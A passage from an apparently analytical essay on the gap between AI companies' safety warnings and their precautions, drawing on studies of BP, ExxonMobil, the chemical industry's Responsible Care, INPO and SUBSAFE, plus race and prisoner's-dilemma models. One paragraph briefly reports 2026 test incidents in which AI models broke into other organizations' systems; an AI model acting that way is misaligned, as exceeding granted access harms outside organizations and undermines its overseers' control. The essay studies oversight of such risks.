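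The tobacco industry's marketing codes also show that companies can use voluntary promises to prevent binding rules. No AI company is publicly known to have written down such a plan, and some have endorsed binding state laws while opposing others.

### Words, pledges, actions and investments

*The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (Li, Trencher and Asuka, 2022) separately measures what the four oil companies said and what they spent, whereas many studies examine one or the other. For each year from 2009 to 2020, it looks for signs that the companies were replacing fossil fuels with clean energy.

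They first counted 39 keywords, such as "low carbon" and "renewable", in the companies' annual reports and divided the counts by the length of each report. They then scored each company on 25 indicators, 14 for pledges and disclosures and 11 for actions. A company got +1 for a pledge or action that supported the transition, −1 for one that worked against it, and 0 if they found no evidence. Finally, they collected figures on investment, production, earnings, reserves and sales.

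Oil companies' talk about climate change grew faster than their pledges or actions. BP's annual report mentioned terms in the climate change category 22 times in 2009 and 326 times in 2020. Pledges also increased, especially at BP and Shell after 2016, but actions lagged behind pledges in most years. Chevron and ExxonMobil never scored above zero for actions.

The companies' record was weakest on investment. From 2010 to the third quarter of 2018, BP put a little over 2 percent of its capital spending into low-carbon energy, Shell put in 1.33 percent, and the two American companies each put in less than a quarter of 1 percent. BP had the largest renewable capacity of the four, equivalent to about two large gas-fired power plants.

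Some oil companies' actions directly conflicted with their pledges. In its 2019 annual report, BP pledged to shift investment away from oil and gas, but it added 58,000 square kilometers of new exploration territory the same year. Shell pledged to invest $1 billion to $2 billion a year in renewables from 2018 to 2020, but disclosed a figure only for 2020, when it spent $0.9 billion. Li and colleagues describe this as less than half of what Shell had pledged, which is true only of the $2 billion upper figure.

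Five of the study's 11 action indicators measure whether a company has written a concrete strategy, such as a plan for reaching net-zero emissions. A written strategy is closer to a commitment than to practice, so the actions scores may overstate what the companies did. Keyword counts are also a crude measure of what executives care about. ExxonMobil published only short summaries in most years, which probably inflated its figures.

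Even a fall in production doesn't necessarily show that an oil company is committed to an energy transition. ExxonMobil talked less about a transition than BP or Shell did, yet it was the only one of the four companies whose oil and gas output fell steadily, by about 17 percent from 2011 to 2020. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the market.

Researchers could adapt the design to AI, as this table suggests.

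| Measure | Evidence in the oil study | Possible evidence for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words | Keywords in annual reports | Leaders' dated statements about catastrophe, separated by audience |
| Pledges | 14 indicators, scored every year | Promises in each version of a company's safety framework |
| Actions | 11 indicators, scored every year | Tests, safeguards and delays that outsiders can confirm |
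| Investments | Capital spending, production and earnings | Shares of computing power and staff time that go to safety |

The *AI Safety Index* covers most of these subjects but averages them into one grade. Separate yearly scores would show whether a company's pledges were growing faster than its actions. The −1 score would also be useful because it would distinguish a company that weakens a safeguard from one that never had it. Investments would be the hardest part to copy. Oil companies must publish their capital spending, but they disclosed so little about clean energy that Li and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates. AI companies disclose even less about their safety budgets.

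### BP before and after Texas City

The gap between BP's safety promises and its practice had much more immediate consequences than the gap between its climate pledges and its investments, which developed slowly.

In 2000, BP's refinery complex at Grangemouth in Scotland had three potentially deadly accidents in two weeks. British regulators concluded that BP's policies "set high expectations" but that the company didn't consistently meet them, for organizational and cultural reasons. That October, BP's chief executive told staff in the company magazine that BP would learn the lessons. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill reports in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) that in 2002 BP considered replacing outdated equipment at its refinery in Texas City, Texas. The equipment had already caused several serious releases, but BP decided not to replace it, partly because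 of the cost. On March 23, 2005, an explosion involving that equipment killed 15 people and injured more than 170.

On the advice of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP paid for an independent panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found "material deficiencies" and concluded that BP's leaders had not made process safety a core value, as EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007) reported.

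Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and leaks, for example by maintaining equipment and analyzing hazards. Occupational safety means preventing everyday accidents such as falls and sprains. BP had reduced everyday injuries. The panel said BP "mistakenly interpreted" this as a sign that its process safety was acceptable, according to CBS News.

This mistake is easy to make. Suppose a refinery has 50 minor injuries a year and a 1 in 50 annual chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people. Its managers halve the injuries to 25 but neglect the equipment, which doubles the chance of an explosion to 1 in 25. In most years, the drop in injuries is the only change anyone sees, yet expected deaths have doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 a year.

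An AI company could make the same mistake by tracking how often its chatbot gives a harmful answer. That rate can fall every month while the company's security against foreign spies gets worse.

The Baker Panel's findings also show how hard it is to prove intent. The panel doubted that BP had always given its refineries the resources they needed for process safety. But even though BP had set up the panel itself, the panel didn't have enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld money. Outsiders judging an AI company's motives from public documents have much less information.

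BP agreed to let an independent expert monitor how it carried out the panel's recommendations. He reported that BP had met nearly all of its 2009 refinery milestones on schedule but that much work remained. BP's sustainability review for that year repeated the goal of "no accidents, no harm to people and no damage to the environment". In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest oil spill in American waters.

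The monitor had done nothing wrong, since his job was to watch refineries, not oil rigs. BP's recent safety record in the Gulf had reportedly been excellent. But the sequence shows that a company can meet its milestones in one part of its business while a disaster develops in another. An AI company that follows its framework for new releases could similarly miss a danger in the models its own staff use.

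Transocean, the contractor that operated the Deepwater Horizon, had commissioned a survey of its crews that hinted at problems on the rig about five weeks before the explosion. Of the crew members surveyed, 46 percent thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15 percent thought there weren't always enough people to work safely. These figures are less damning than they look in hindsight, because the reviewers rated the rig relatively strong in many areas of safety management, and without equivalent figures for other rigs it is hard to say whether its crew was unusually afraid. But a similar survey at AI companies could at least show where to look for problems.

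The commission also blamed the way the industry set its safety standards. The American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the standards that federal regulators adopted, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that the institute's standards had increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". The institute had resisted a rule that would have made every company adopt a full safety management system, although many of its members already worked under such rules in the North Sea. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked. Working conditions in the two regions differ, but many of the same companies operated in both, so corporate culture alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

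### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried to regulate itself after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1989, its main American trade association started a program called Responsible Care, which every member had to join. Members agreed to follow more than 100 management practices, covering matters such as pollution, emergency planning and process safety.

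The program specified what companies should do but not what they should achieve. A company had to work continually on reducing its waste, for example, but could choose its own target. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the program. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reported that the association had never expelled a member for this reason.

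King and Lenox wanted to know whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. Since 1987, American law had required factories to report how much of each toxic chemical they released. The researchers used these reports for 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, over ten years. They calculated each plant's performance in three steps:

- They multiplied the pounds of each of 246 chemicals by a measure of its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol.
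- They worked out how much pollution to expect from a plant of that size making that kind of product in that year.
- They subtracted the expected amount from the actual amount. A plant with a positive score was dirtier than similar plants.

Members started out dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business and improved more slowly. The second result weakened when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, so they were cautious about concluding that the program did harm. They were more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster.

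The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the period. Comparing members with non-members suggests that this was not a success for Responsible Care, although members could easily have presented it as one. After the program began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, which had made no promise, but by less than two points among members (10.8 − 9.1 = 1.7). When the researchers compared plants instead of companies, the increases were about 13 points for non-members and six for members.

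King and Lenox thought some companies had joined to avoid scrutiny, because the public finds it harder to tell which companies are dirty when they all display the same badge. Alternatively, members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look worse than they were.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), dealt more directly with the problem that companies that choose to join differ from those that don't. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program.

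The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a better result for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* estimated that membership cut serious accidents by 69 percent, from 4.31 to 1.32 per 100 plants a year. They suggested that preventing accidents pays for itself through lower liability and insurance costs and mostly takes management attention, while cutting pollution requires expensive equipment and often brings no financial return.

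This explanation is plausible, but the 69 percent figure depends heavily on how it was estimated. In the raw data, member plants had more accidents than other plants (1.59 against 1.12 per 100 plants a year). The estimate is right only if members would have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members without the program. Another of the economists' methods gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

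If the explanation is right, AI companies should be most likely to keep safety promises that also protect them from lawsuits or improve their products. They have less financial reason to prevent a catastrophe so large that it would bankrupt them anyway.

### Adding outside inspectors

Critics of Responsible Care thought independent checks would fix it, and the industry partly agreed. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that by 2002 the industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a security program with outside verification. From 2005, every member needed third-party certification.

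The change gave researchers a natural experiment. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,460 plants. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but they probably would have detected a large one.

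One reason may be that certifiers can confirm that a company follows its procedures without checking whether the procedures work. Outside reviews of whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks have the same weakness.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut sulfur oxide emissions by 45 percent since 2017. It doesn't compare members with non-members, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement would have happened without Responsible Care.

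### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A presidential panel had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO sends teams of experienced plant operators to inspect each plant, then rates it.

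A bad rating from INPO can affect a plant's operation and what it pays the industry's collective insurance company. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. If persuasion fails, INPO can go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It had done this twice by 2000, according to King and Lenox, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

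The companies also have a financial reason to want one another strictly inspected. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own insurance, all reactor owners share the excess cost. If the excess were $10 billion and were split equally across 100 reactors, owners would owe $100 million per reactor. Jack Devanney, an opinionated blogger on nuclear power, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and believes it explains why the industry acted so quickly without a law requiring it. He adds that a plant that wasn't a member would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

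| Feature | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who checks members | Each company checks itself | Experienced operators from outside the plant |
| Consequences of poor performance | Possible expulsion, which had never happened by 2000 | Pressure to shut down, higher insurance costs, a report to the regulator |
| Who pays for a member's accident | Mainly that company | All reactor owners, above a certain amount |
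| Competition between members | Ordinary commercial competition | Much weaker, because of government regulation |
| Evidence that it works | Statistical comparisons with non-members, mostly negative for pollution | Case studies and expert opinion, mostly positive |

The evidence that INPO made nuclear plants safer is weaker than its reputation suggests. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who concluded that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. William Reilly, who co-chaired the Deepwater Horizon commission, called it a "great success" as a complement to government regulation. But nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO, because every American nuclear plant takes part, which leaves researchers no non-members to compare them with, and the government was regulating the same plants.

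No one can say which of INPO's features matters most. Certification of Responsible Care members suggests that inspection alone may achieve little. King and Lenox suspected that enforceable penalties from well-informed outsiders made the decisive difference. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later said that effective programs also need impartial evaluation and a way to revise their rules.

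The oil industry considered copying INPO after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, this would be difficult because the oil industry had far more companies and more varied technology, and its executives worried about revealing trade secrets to competitors. Only 26 companies ran American nuclear plants, on 66 sites, and they used similar technology.

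The leading AI companies resemble the nuclear industry in some of these ways. There are even fewer of them, they build similar models, and a disaster at one would probably damage them all. But they guard their methods at least as closely as oil companies do, and they compete much harder than electric utilities. A utility that shuts a reactor for three months loses revenue but doesn't permanently lose customers to a rival, whereas an AI company fears that a similar pause would leave it behind its competitors.

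### What carries over to AI

King and Lenox needed hundreds of companies for their statistics, but the *AI Safety Index* covers nine. That is too few to separate the effect of a promise from the other differences between the companies, however much data there is on each. The ExxonMobil study is easier to apply to AI companies because it needs only one. Researchers could compare an AI company's internal forecasts of its models' abilities with what the models later did, and with what its executives were telling the public at the time.

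That would require internal documents. Before researchers had them in the tobacco and oil cases, they could show that the companies' public claims were wrong, but not that people inside knew better. Journalists published Exxon's early climate memos in 2015, 38 years after the first warning in them. If the AI leaders who expect dramatic changes within a few years are right, historians' methods will be too slow for AI, and someone will need to see the documents before the decisions are final. METR's work inside Anthropic is a small step in that direction.

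The need for sanctions also applies to AI. Most AI commitments resemble Responsible Care in its early years because companies choose their own standards, largely assess themselves, and face little more than embarrassment if they fall short. State laws such as California's have begun to add legal penalties. INPO's history suggests that rivals will police one another if they must pay for one another's accidents, and some proposals for AI insurance draw on this idea.

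Sanctions also need someone inside the organization with the authority to impose them. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. After the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created a safety program called SUBSAFE, which divides power among three groups. Program managers are responsible for cost and schedule but can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, while a third group enforces the safety rules. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that the Navy has not lost a submarine certified under the program. At Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, the executives responsible for commercial success normally make the final decision on a release, though their boards have some oversight. The comparison has limits because the Navy isn't under commercial pressure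 to release submarines before a competitor.

### What AI lacks

The older studies could compare companies' words with accidents, emissions or temperatures. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 304 serious accidents to analyze. There has been no AI catastrophe, and that absence proves very little. The invented executive, for example, saw a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years. The chance of getting through the decade is 90 percent if the executive is right and 100 percent if there is no danger at all. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely should, after a decade without extinction, still give the executive a 47 percent chance of having been right (0.9 ÷ 1.9).

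Researchers could eventually build a record from smaller incidents, such as those in 2026 when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems during tests. They could count these the way inspectors count leaks at refineries. But the count depends on how hard a company looks. Anthropic found a fourth incident only when it searched again, and a company that never searched would have reported none. King and Lenox similarly worried that chemical companies that measured their emissions carefully might report more of them, even though the law required all companies to report.

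AI also has no agreed measure of safety. Every year, chemical plants report how many pounds of the same listed substances they release. Experts disagree about how toxic these substances are, and the toxicity scale King and Lenox used correlated only weakly with some others. But because every plant reported the same kind of data, the researchers could repeat their analysis with a different scale, and they got the same result. AI companies choose many of their own tests and change them as models improve. Even when two companies test for the same danger, such as help with biological weapons, they may use different questions, safeguards and definitions of failure, and a researcher can't make the results comparable by choosing a new scale.

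## Explanations for the gap

Researchers can't use statistics to determine why AI companies take fewer precautions than their leaders' warnings seem to call for, because there are too few companies and no agreed measure of safety. But different explanations imply that different precautions would be missing, so which ones are missing is evidence about the cause.

### Competition

The companies mostly blame competition. *Pacing the Frontier* says that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. Anthropic calls this a "collective action problem" and cites it as the reason for rewriting its safety framework. Axios calls it a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

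Suppose Northmoor, the invented company, has one rival, Eastlake. Each can either wait until its precautions are ready or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company, accounting for the chance of a catastrophe.

| | Eastlake holds back | Eastlake races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Northmoor holds back | 3 each | Northmoor 0, Eastlake 4 |
| Northmoor races | Northmoor 4, Eastlake 0 | 1 each |

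If Eastlake holds back, Northmoor gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Eastlake races, Northmoor gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for Northmoor either way, and the same is true for Eastlake. So they both race and get 1 each, though both would prefer to hold back together and get 3 each.

An agreement to hold back doesn't help if either company can break it secretly. Suppose inspectors watch both companies, and if they catch one racing in time, the other races too and both get 1. If q is the chance of getting caught, the expected value of secret racing is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4, or 4 − 3q. Holding back is worth 3, so it is the better choice once q exceeds one third. The more a winner stands to gain, the better the inspections have to be. If winning alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the inspectors would have to catch a cheat at least 78 percent of the time (10 − 9q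 = 3).

Inspections also can't help if one of the companies doesn't want joint restraint. According to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg opposed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of its release, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralizing control were more dangerous. If he would rather everyone raced than slowed down, Meta isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Demis Hassabis does behave like someone in one, since two weeks before the statement he proposed an American-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary.

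*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a fuller model two years before OpenAI was founded. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

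Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, the team chooses full safety.

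With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, the safety level s is one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. If there are two teams but they mind each other's success half as much (e = 0.5), the chance falls to zero.

If the two original teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. This is consistent with the inspection example because those inspectors reveal whether a rival is keeping an agreement, whereas the teams in the model learn who is ahead and have no agreement to keep. Real inspectors would probably reveal something about both compliance and who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the race but don't model how anyone would enforce them.

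This model assumes that safety always slows a company down, so it can explain only why companies skip precautions that do. If competition were the main cause of the gap, every company should already take the precautions that don't slow it down. But most of the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* publish no full whistleblowing policy, and only two of the 12 companies in SaferAI's study had promised outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks. Fear of exposing secrets to rivals could explain some reluctance about these reviews, but it's hard to see how it would stop a company from protecting employees who report a danger.

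Competition is a much better explanation for why companies omit expensive safety practices. It fits the short training pauses of 2026, the competitor clauses in several frameworks and the end of Anthropic's pause pledge. But Anthropic weakened its promise because it expected a situation in which careful developers pause and the least careful set the pace, which it concedes "has not yet arisen".

### Commercial pressure

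A company that owes large sums for computing power needs its sales to grow even if every rival slows down. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, which would be about $220 million a day if spread evenly over ten years. The pressure to grow also extends well beyond the companies' own investors. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market, and with it a record one-third of American wealth, is tied to expectations about AI.

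The companies' leaders acknowledge this pressure. Anthropic writes that its safety goals can require "sacrifices" from several parts of the company and conflict with commercial priorities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026) warned of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives".

Commercial pressure and competition usually discourage the same precautions, but only commercial pressure discourages those that would reduce sales without sacrificing a technical lead. For example, a company under commercial pressure would resist moving chips from customers to safety research even if it didn't fear falling behind. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team is consistent with commercial pressure, since Jan Leike complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products".

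Commercial incentives don't seem to explain the whole gap. OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted access to their most capable models, and Anthropic gave up Pentagon business. Demands from outside investors can't fully explain it either, because DeepSeek got an F from the index's reviewers even though Liang Wenfeng funds it largely out of his own hedge fund.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 offers a way to test this explanation. If shareholders' demands matter, the company should become less willing to delay releases or turn down customers after the listing, even when its rivals are no closer than before. The shares have traded for only a few weeks, which is too short a time to judge.

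### Decoupling

Competition and commercial pressure don't easily explain why companies lack cheap safety checks. Another explanation, from organization theory, is decoupling, the separation of an organization's formal policies from its daily work.

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations often adopt policies because society expects a responsible organization to have them. The policies bring legitimacy and support whether or not they are effective. Following them strictly would interfere with the organization's work, so managers keep policy and practice separate and avoid looking closely at how they differ. Hospitals, for example, "try to ignore information on cure rates". The people involved needn't be dishonest. Staff often do their best informally, and outsiders such as government agencies also prefer to take the policies at face value.

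If AI companies decouple their safety frameworks from their practices, the frameworks should look alike while the practices differ, the goals should be vague, and the companies should avoid inspection. The frameworks fit the first two predictions fairly well. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, and SaferAI found much of the wording too vague to check. But companies would also write similar documents if they were copying a good idea, so whether they accept inspection is a better test. A company held back only by competition should accept inspectors who keep its secrets and don't delay its work, while a decoupled company would still avoid them.

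Anthropic partly passes this test because it let METR investigate its research for eleven weeks. But in July 2026 it stopped promising to show its unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and to give the rest a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic describes the change as a security measure for a growing company, which is reasonable, but it also means that fewer employees can check the company's reasoning.

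Meyer and Rowan also thought that an organization damages its legitimacy if it openly admits that its formal structure doesn't fit its work. Anthropic made a similar admission when it published a list of precautions that it recommends to the whole industry but doesn't promise to take itself. A company that mainly wanted its policy to look good would have little reason to publish such a list.

Researchers can sometimes measure decoupling directly. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, studied large American companies that adopted stock buyback programs in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when they were under pressure to show that they controlled their managers. Some carried out the programs, while others left them largely symbolic. The nearest equivalent in AI is OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its computing power, but outsiders would need the company's internal records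 to compare the pledge with what it provided.

A policy can also fail even when a company follows it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the gap between policy and practice has drawn attention away from a more common gap between means and ends, in which an organization does everything its policy requires but the policy does little for the goal. They expected this second gap to lead to more complex internal structures, perpetual reform, and resources diverted from the organization's main goals.

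Anthropic shows some signs of all three. It has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The policy now involves risk reports, roadmaps, updates between reports and outside reviewers whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. In 2024, the company admitted that testing too often had kept staff from improving the tests. AI changes so quickly that the policy would probably need frequent revisions anyway, so the first two signs are weak evidence.

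Checking compliance can't reveal this kind of decoupling, because a company could comply fully with its framework and still have the problem. Detecting it would require testing whether models become safer when a company follows its framework more fully. The 2026 break-ins are a discouraging sign, since they happened at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest scores in SaferAI's study. Companies that monitor their models less closely may have had similar incidents without noticing.

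### Strategic talk

The explanations so far assume that leaders roughly mean what they say about the danger. If they exaggerate it to attract customers or obtain favorable laws, the total gap is smaller than it looks, because their real beliefs call for fewer precautions than their public statements do.

Critics of *Pacing the Frontier* disagreed about what its supporters stood to gain. According to Huxiu, some suspected that the leading companies had fallen behind and wanted regulation to change the rules of competition. After several American chief executives called for a slowdown in September, China described the appeals as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A slowdown meant to hold back China makes most sense if the American companies are ahead, since it would help preserve their lead. A company can look self-interested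 whether it is ahead or behind, so having a motive proves very little.

A better test is whether leaders keep warning people when doing so is against their interests, and whether they support rules that would bind their own companies. Anthropic does fairly well on both counts. Several researchers spoke about extinction just before its share sale, Amodei publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had said, and the company endorsed state laws that apply to it. If frightening people were profitable, Nvidia's Jensen Huang would also have good reason to do it, but he has dismissed Amodei's warnings.

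Altman's record fits strategic talk better than sincere belief, because he became more reassuring in 2025 and returned to warnings after a hack embarrassed his company. But he could have honestly changed his mind twice. Strategy would be the better explanation if internal messages from 2025 showed that he was as frightened as before in private while reassuring the public.

If Coxon is right that executives tone down their fears in the press, their public statements are strategic, but most critics suspect them of exaggerating those fears instead.

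### Motivated reasoning

People who want to reach a conclusion often examine evidence against it more critically than evidence for it. They can do this without noticing, so even sincere people can do it. An AI executive has strong reasons to want to believe that continuing to develop AI is the responsible choice, because stopping would mean giving up wealth, influence and their life's work.

In his September essay, Amodei describes Anthropic's course as a "middle way". He argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. He says Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, and to put "prudence over profit". This may all be true, but a sincere person who wanted to keep building AI would also have a motive to believe it.

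Amodei's reasoning isn't completely one-sided. He concluded that the industry must slow down, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, and that is an inconvenient belief for the head of an AI company. His remedy was more convenient, since he wanted to slow improvement without halting training.

Coxon thought Anthropic's staff raced because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. A survey could investigate this by asking employees at three AI companies which of the three is the most responsible. If most employees at each company named their own, at least two of those majorities would be wrong. Part of this result would arise because people join companies they already trust, so the survey would show overconfidence but not its cause.

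A stronger test for bias would look at close decisions, such as whether a model has reached a threshold. If outside experts saw the evidence for 20 separate decisions and split evenly on each, an unbiased company should choose the more convenient answer about ten times. The chance of it doing so 15 or more times is only about 2 percent.

Nobody has published such a count, and the known examples are mixed. Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about its training environments as false alarms, and in its August risk report the company put the acceleration of its research just below the level that mattered. But Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when tests of the model were inconclusive, and OpenAI reported that Astra had reached its most serious threshold.

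### Immature science

Companies may also take too few precautions because nobody knows which ones would be enough. Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about the tests that would show a model has become dangerous or the safeguards that would make it safe.

SaferAI's scores suggest that immature science is not the main problem, because companies are not using all the methods that people already understand. Of the 82 points the median company was missing, 36 (44 percent) were for promises that at least one other company had already put in writing. Immature science can't easily explain those missing points. It also can't explain the lack of any known human uplift trial for the nine flagship models, since researchers already know how to run one.

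A lack of methods explains the gap much better for controlling superhuman AI. A company can't promise to use a method that doesn't exist, and Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for controlling such AI.

Immature science explains why companies don't know how to make superhuman AI safe, but their decision to keep working toward it needs another explanation, such as competition. A company that lacks a safety method can still decide not to build the system that would need it, just as an engineer who can't tell whether a bridge will hold normally closes it.

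### Aspirational talk

A gap between words and actions may sometimes be useful. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) argues that companies' talk about social responsibility can stimulate improvement even when they don't yet live up to it. Once a company has announced an ideal, its staff and critics can demand that it act accordingly.

Anthropic relies on this idea in its safety roadmap. The company promises to grade its own progress publicly, and hopes this will be a "forcing function" for projects that would otherwise lose out to more urgent business. It also says it will try not to lower goals merely because it has missed them.

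Talk doesn't automatically lead to action. *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2019) notes that managers often keep their ambitions vague, because precise ones put some people off and leave less room to maneuver. Outsiders may treat even a vague statement as a promise. BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum", for example, inspired parodies and increased the pressure on the company to phase out fossil fuels, but BP still invested very little in low-carbon energy.

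Employees may also lose patience if leaders talk about safety but don't act on it. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a theoretical article, describes how continuing such talk can lead to a "vicious circle of disengagement". Leike's resignation from OpenAI, after his team did not get the computing power it expected, looks like an example.

Aspirational talk differs from decoupling in how the compliance gap closes. When Northmoor promised eight precautions and took five, its talk was useful if it later took the other three. If it instead cut its promise to five, the talk achieved little, unless the company had discovered that the other three were useless.

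Anthropic built safeguards against biological weapons, as its policy required, but dropped its pledge to pause when keeping it might have meant falling behind competitors.

### How the explanations fit together

Several of these explanations reinforce one another. Immature science makes competition worse, because inspectors can't check whether a rival is being careful enough if nobody agrees on what counts as careful enough. Commercial pressure gives executives a motive to convince themselves to continue. Decoupling and aspirational talk can describe the same framework, since both begin with a promise that practice doesn't match.

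The strategic talk explanation is harder to combine with the others. Leaders face the prisoner's dilemma only if they fear a catastrophe enough to prefer joint restraint, so the dilemma can't explain why a leader who is faking that fear would race. An executive also can't sincerely believe a convenient conclusion and knowingly misrepresent that belief to the public. But motives can differ among people at the same company and change over time in one person.

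The explanations fit some companies better than others. The matches below are tentative, because outsiders know much more about some companies than about others.

| Company | Best explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence that fits less well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Competition, with some aspirational talk | Promises to delay that depend on rivals; safeguards it built to meet its earlier policy | No published checks on how well its whistleblowing system works |
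| OpenAI | Commercial pressure, with some strategic talk | Superalignment's small share of computing power; Altman's changing positions on regulation | A delay to Astra because of the company's own tests |
| Google DeepMind | Decoupling between the laboratory and its parent company | Hassabis's support for a body that could slow the industry; Google's opposition to safety bills | A large body of published safety research |
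| xAI | Decoupling | A late framework with procedures it "may utilize"; no known safety research | Musk's support for SB 1047 |

Google DeepMind is an unusual case of decoupling because the separation is partly between Hassabis's laboratory and Google's lobbyists. Meyer and Rowan expected an organization's parts to become disconnected from each other as well as from its policies.

The gap is smaller at Meta and Mistral, whose leaders mostly play down catastrophic risk. There is too little public evidence of what DeepSeek's and Alibaba's leaders believe to tell whether those companies have a gap.

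Z.ai is the most puzzling case, because Zhang Peng has endorsed a ban on superintelligence but his company has published no safety framework that its practice could depart from. Competition might explain why Z.ai doesn't stop developing AI, but publishing a framework would hardly slow it down. Z.ai says it has an internal strategy. If it does, part of the apparent gap may come from secrecy, and an outside review of the strategy would help settle the question.

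## What narrows the gap

The right remedy depends on the cause. If companies skip precautions because of competition, a remedy has to bind all of them, but if their policies exist mainly for show, inspectors are needed. Most remedies that legislators and campaigners have tried on AI companies are less than two years old, so some of the best evidence about such remedies comes from other industries.

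### Laws that make companies follow a framework

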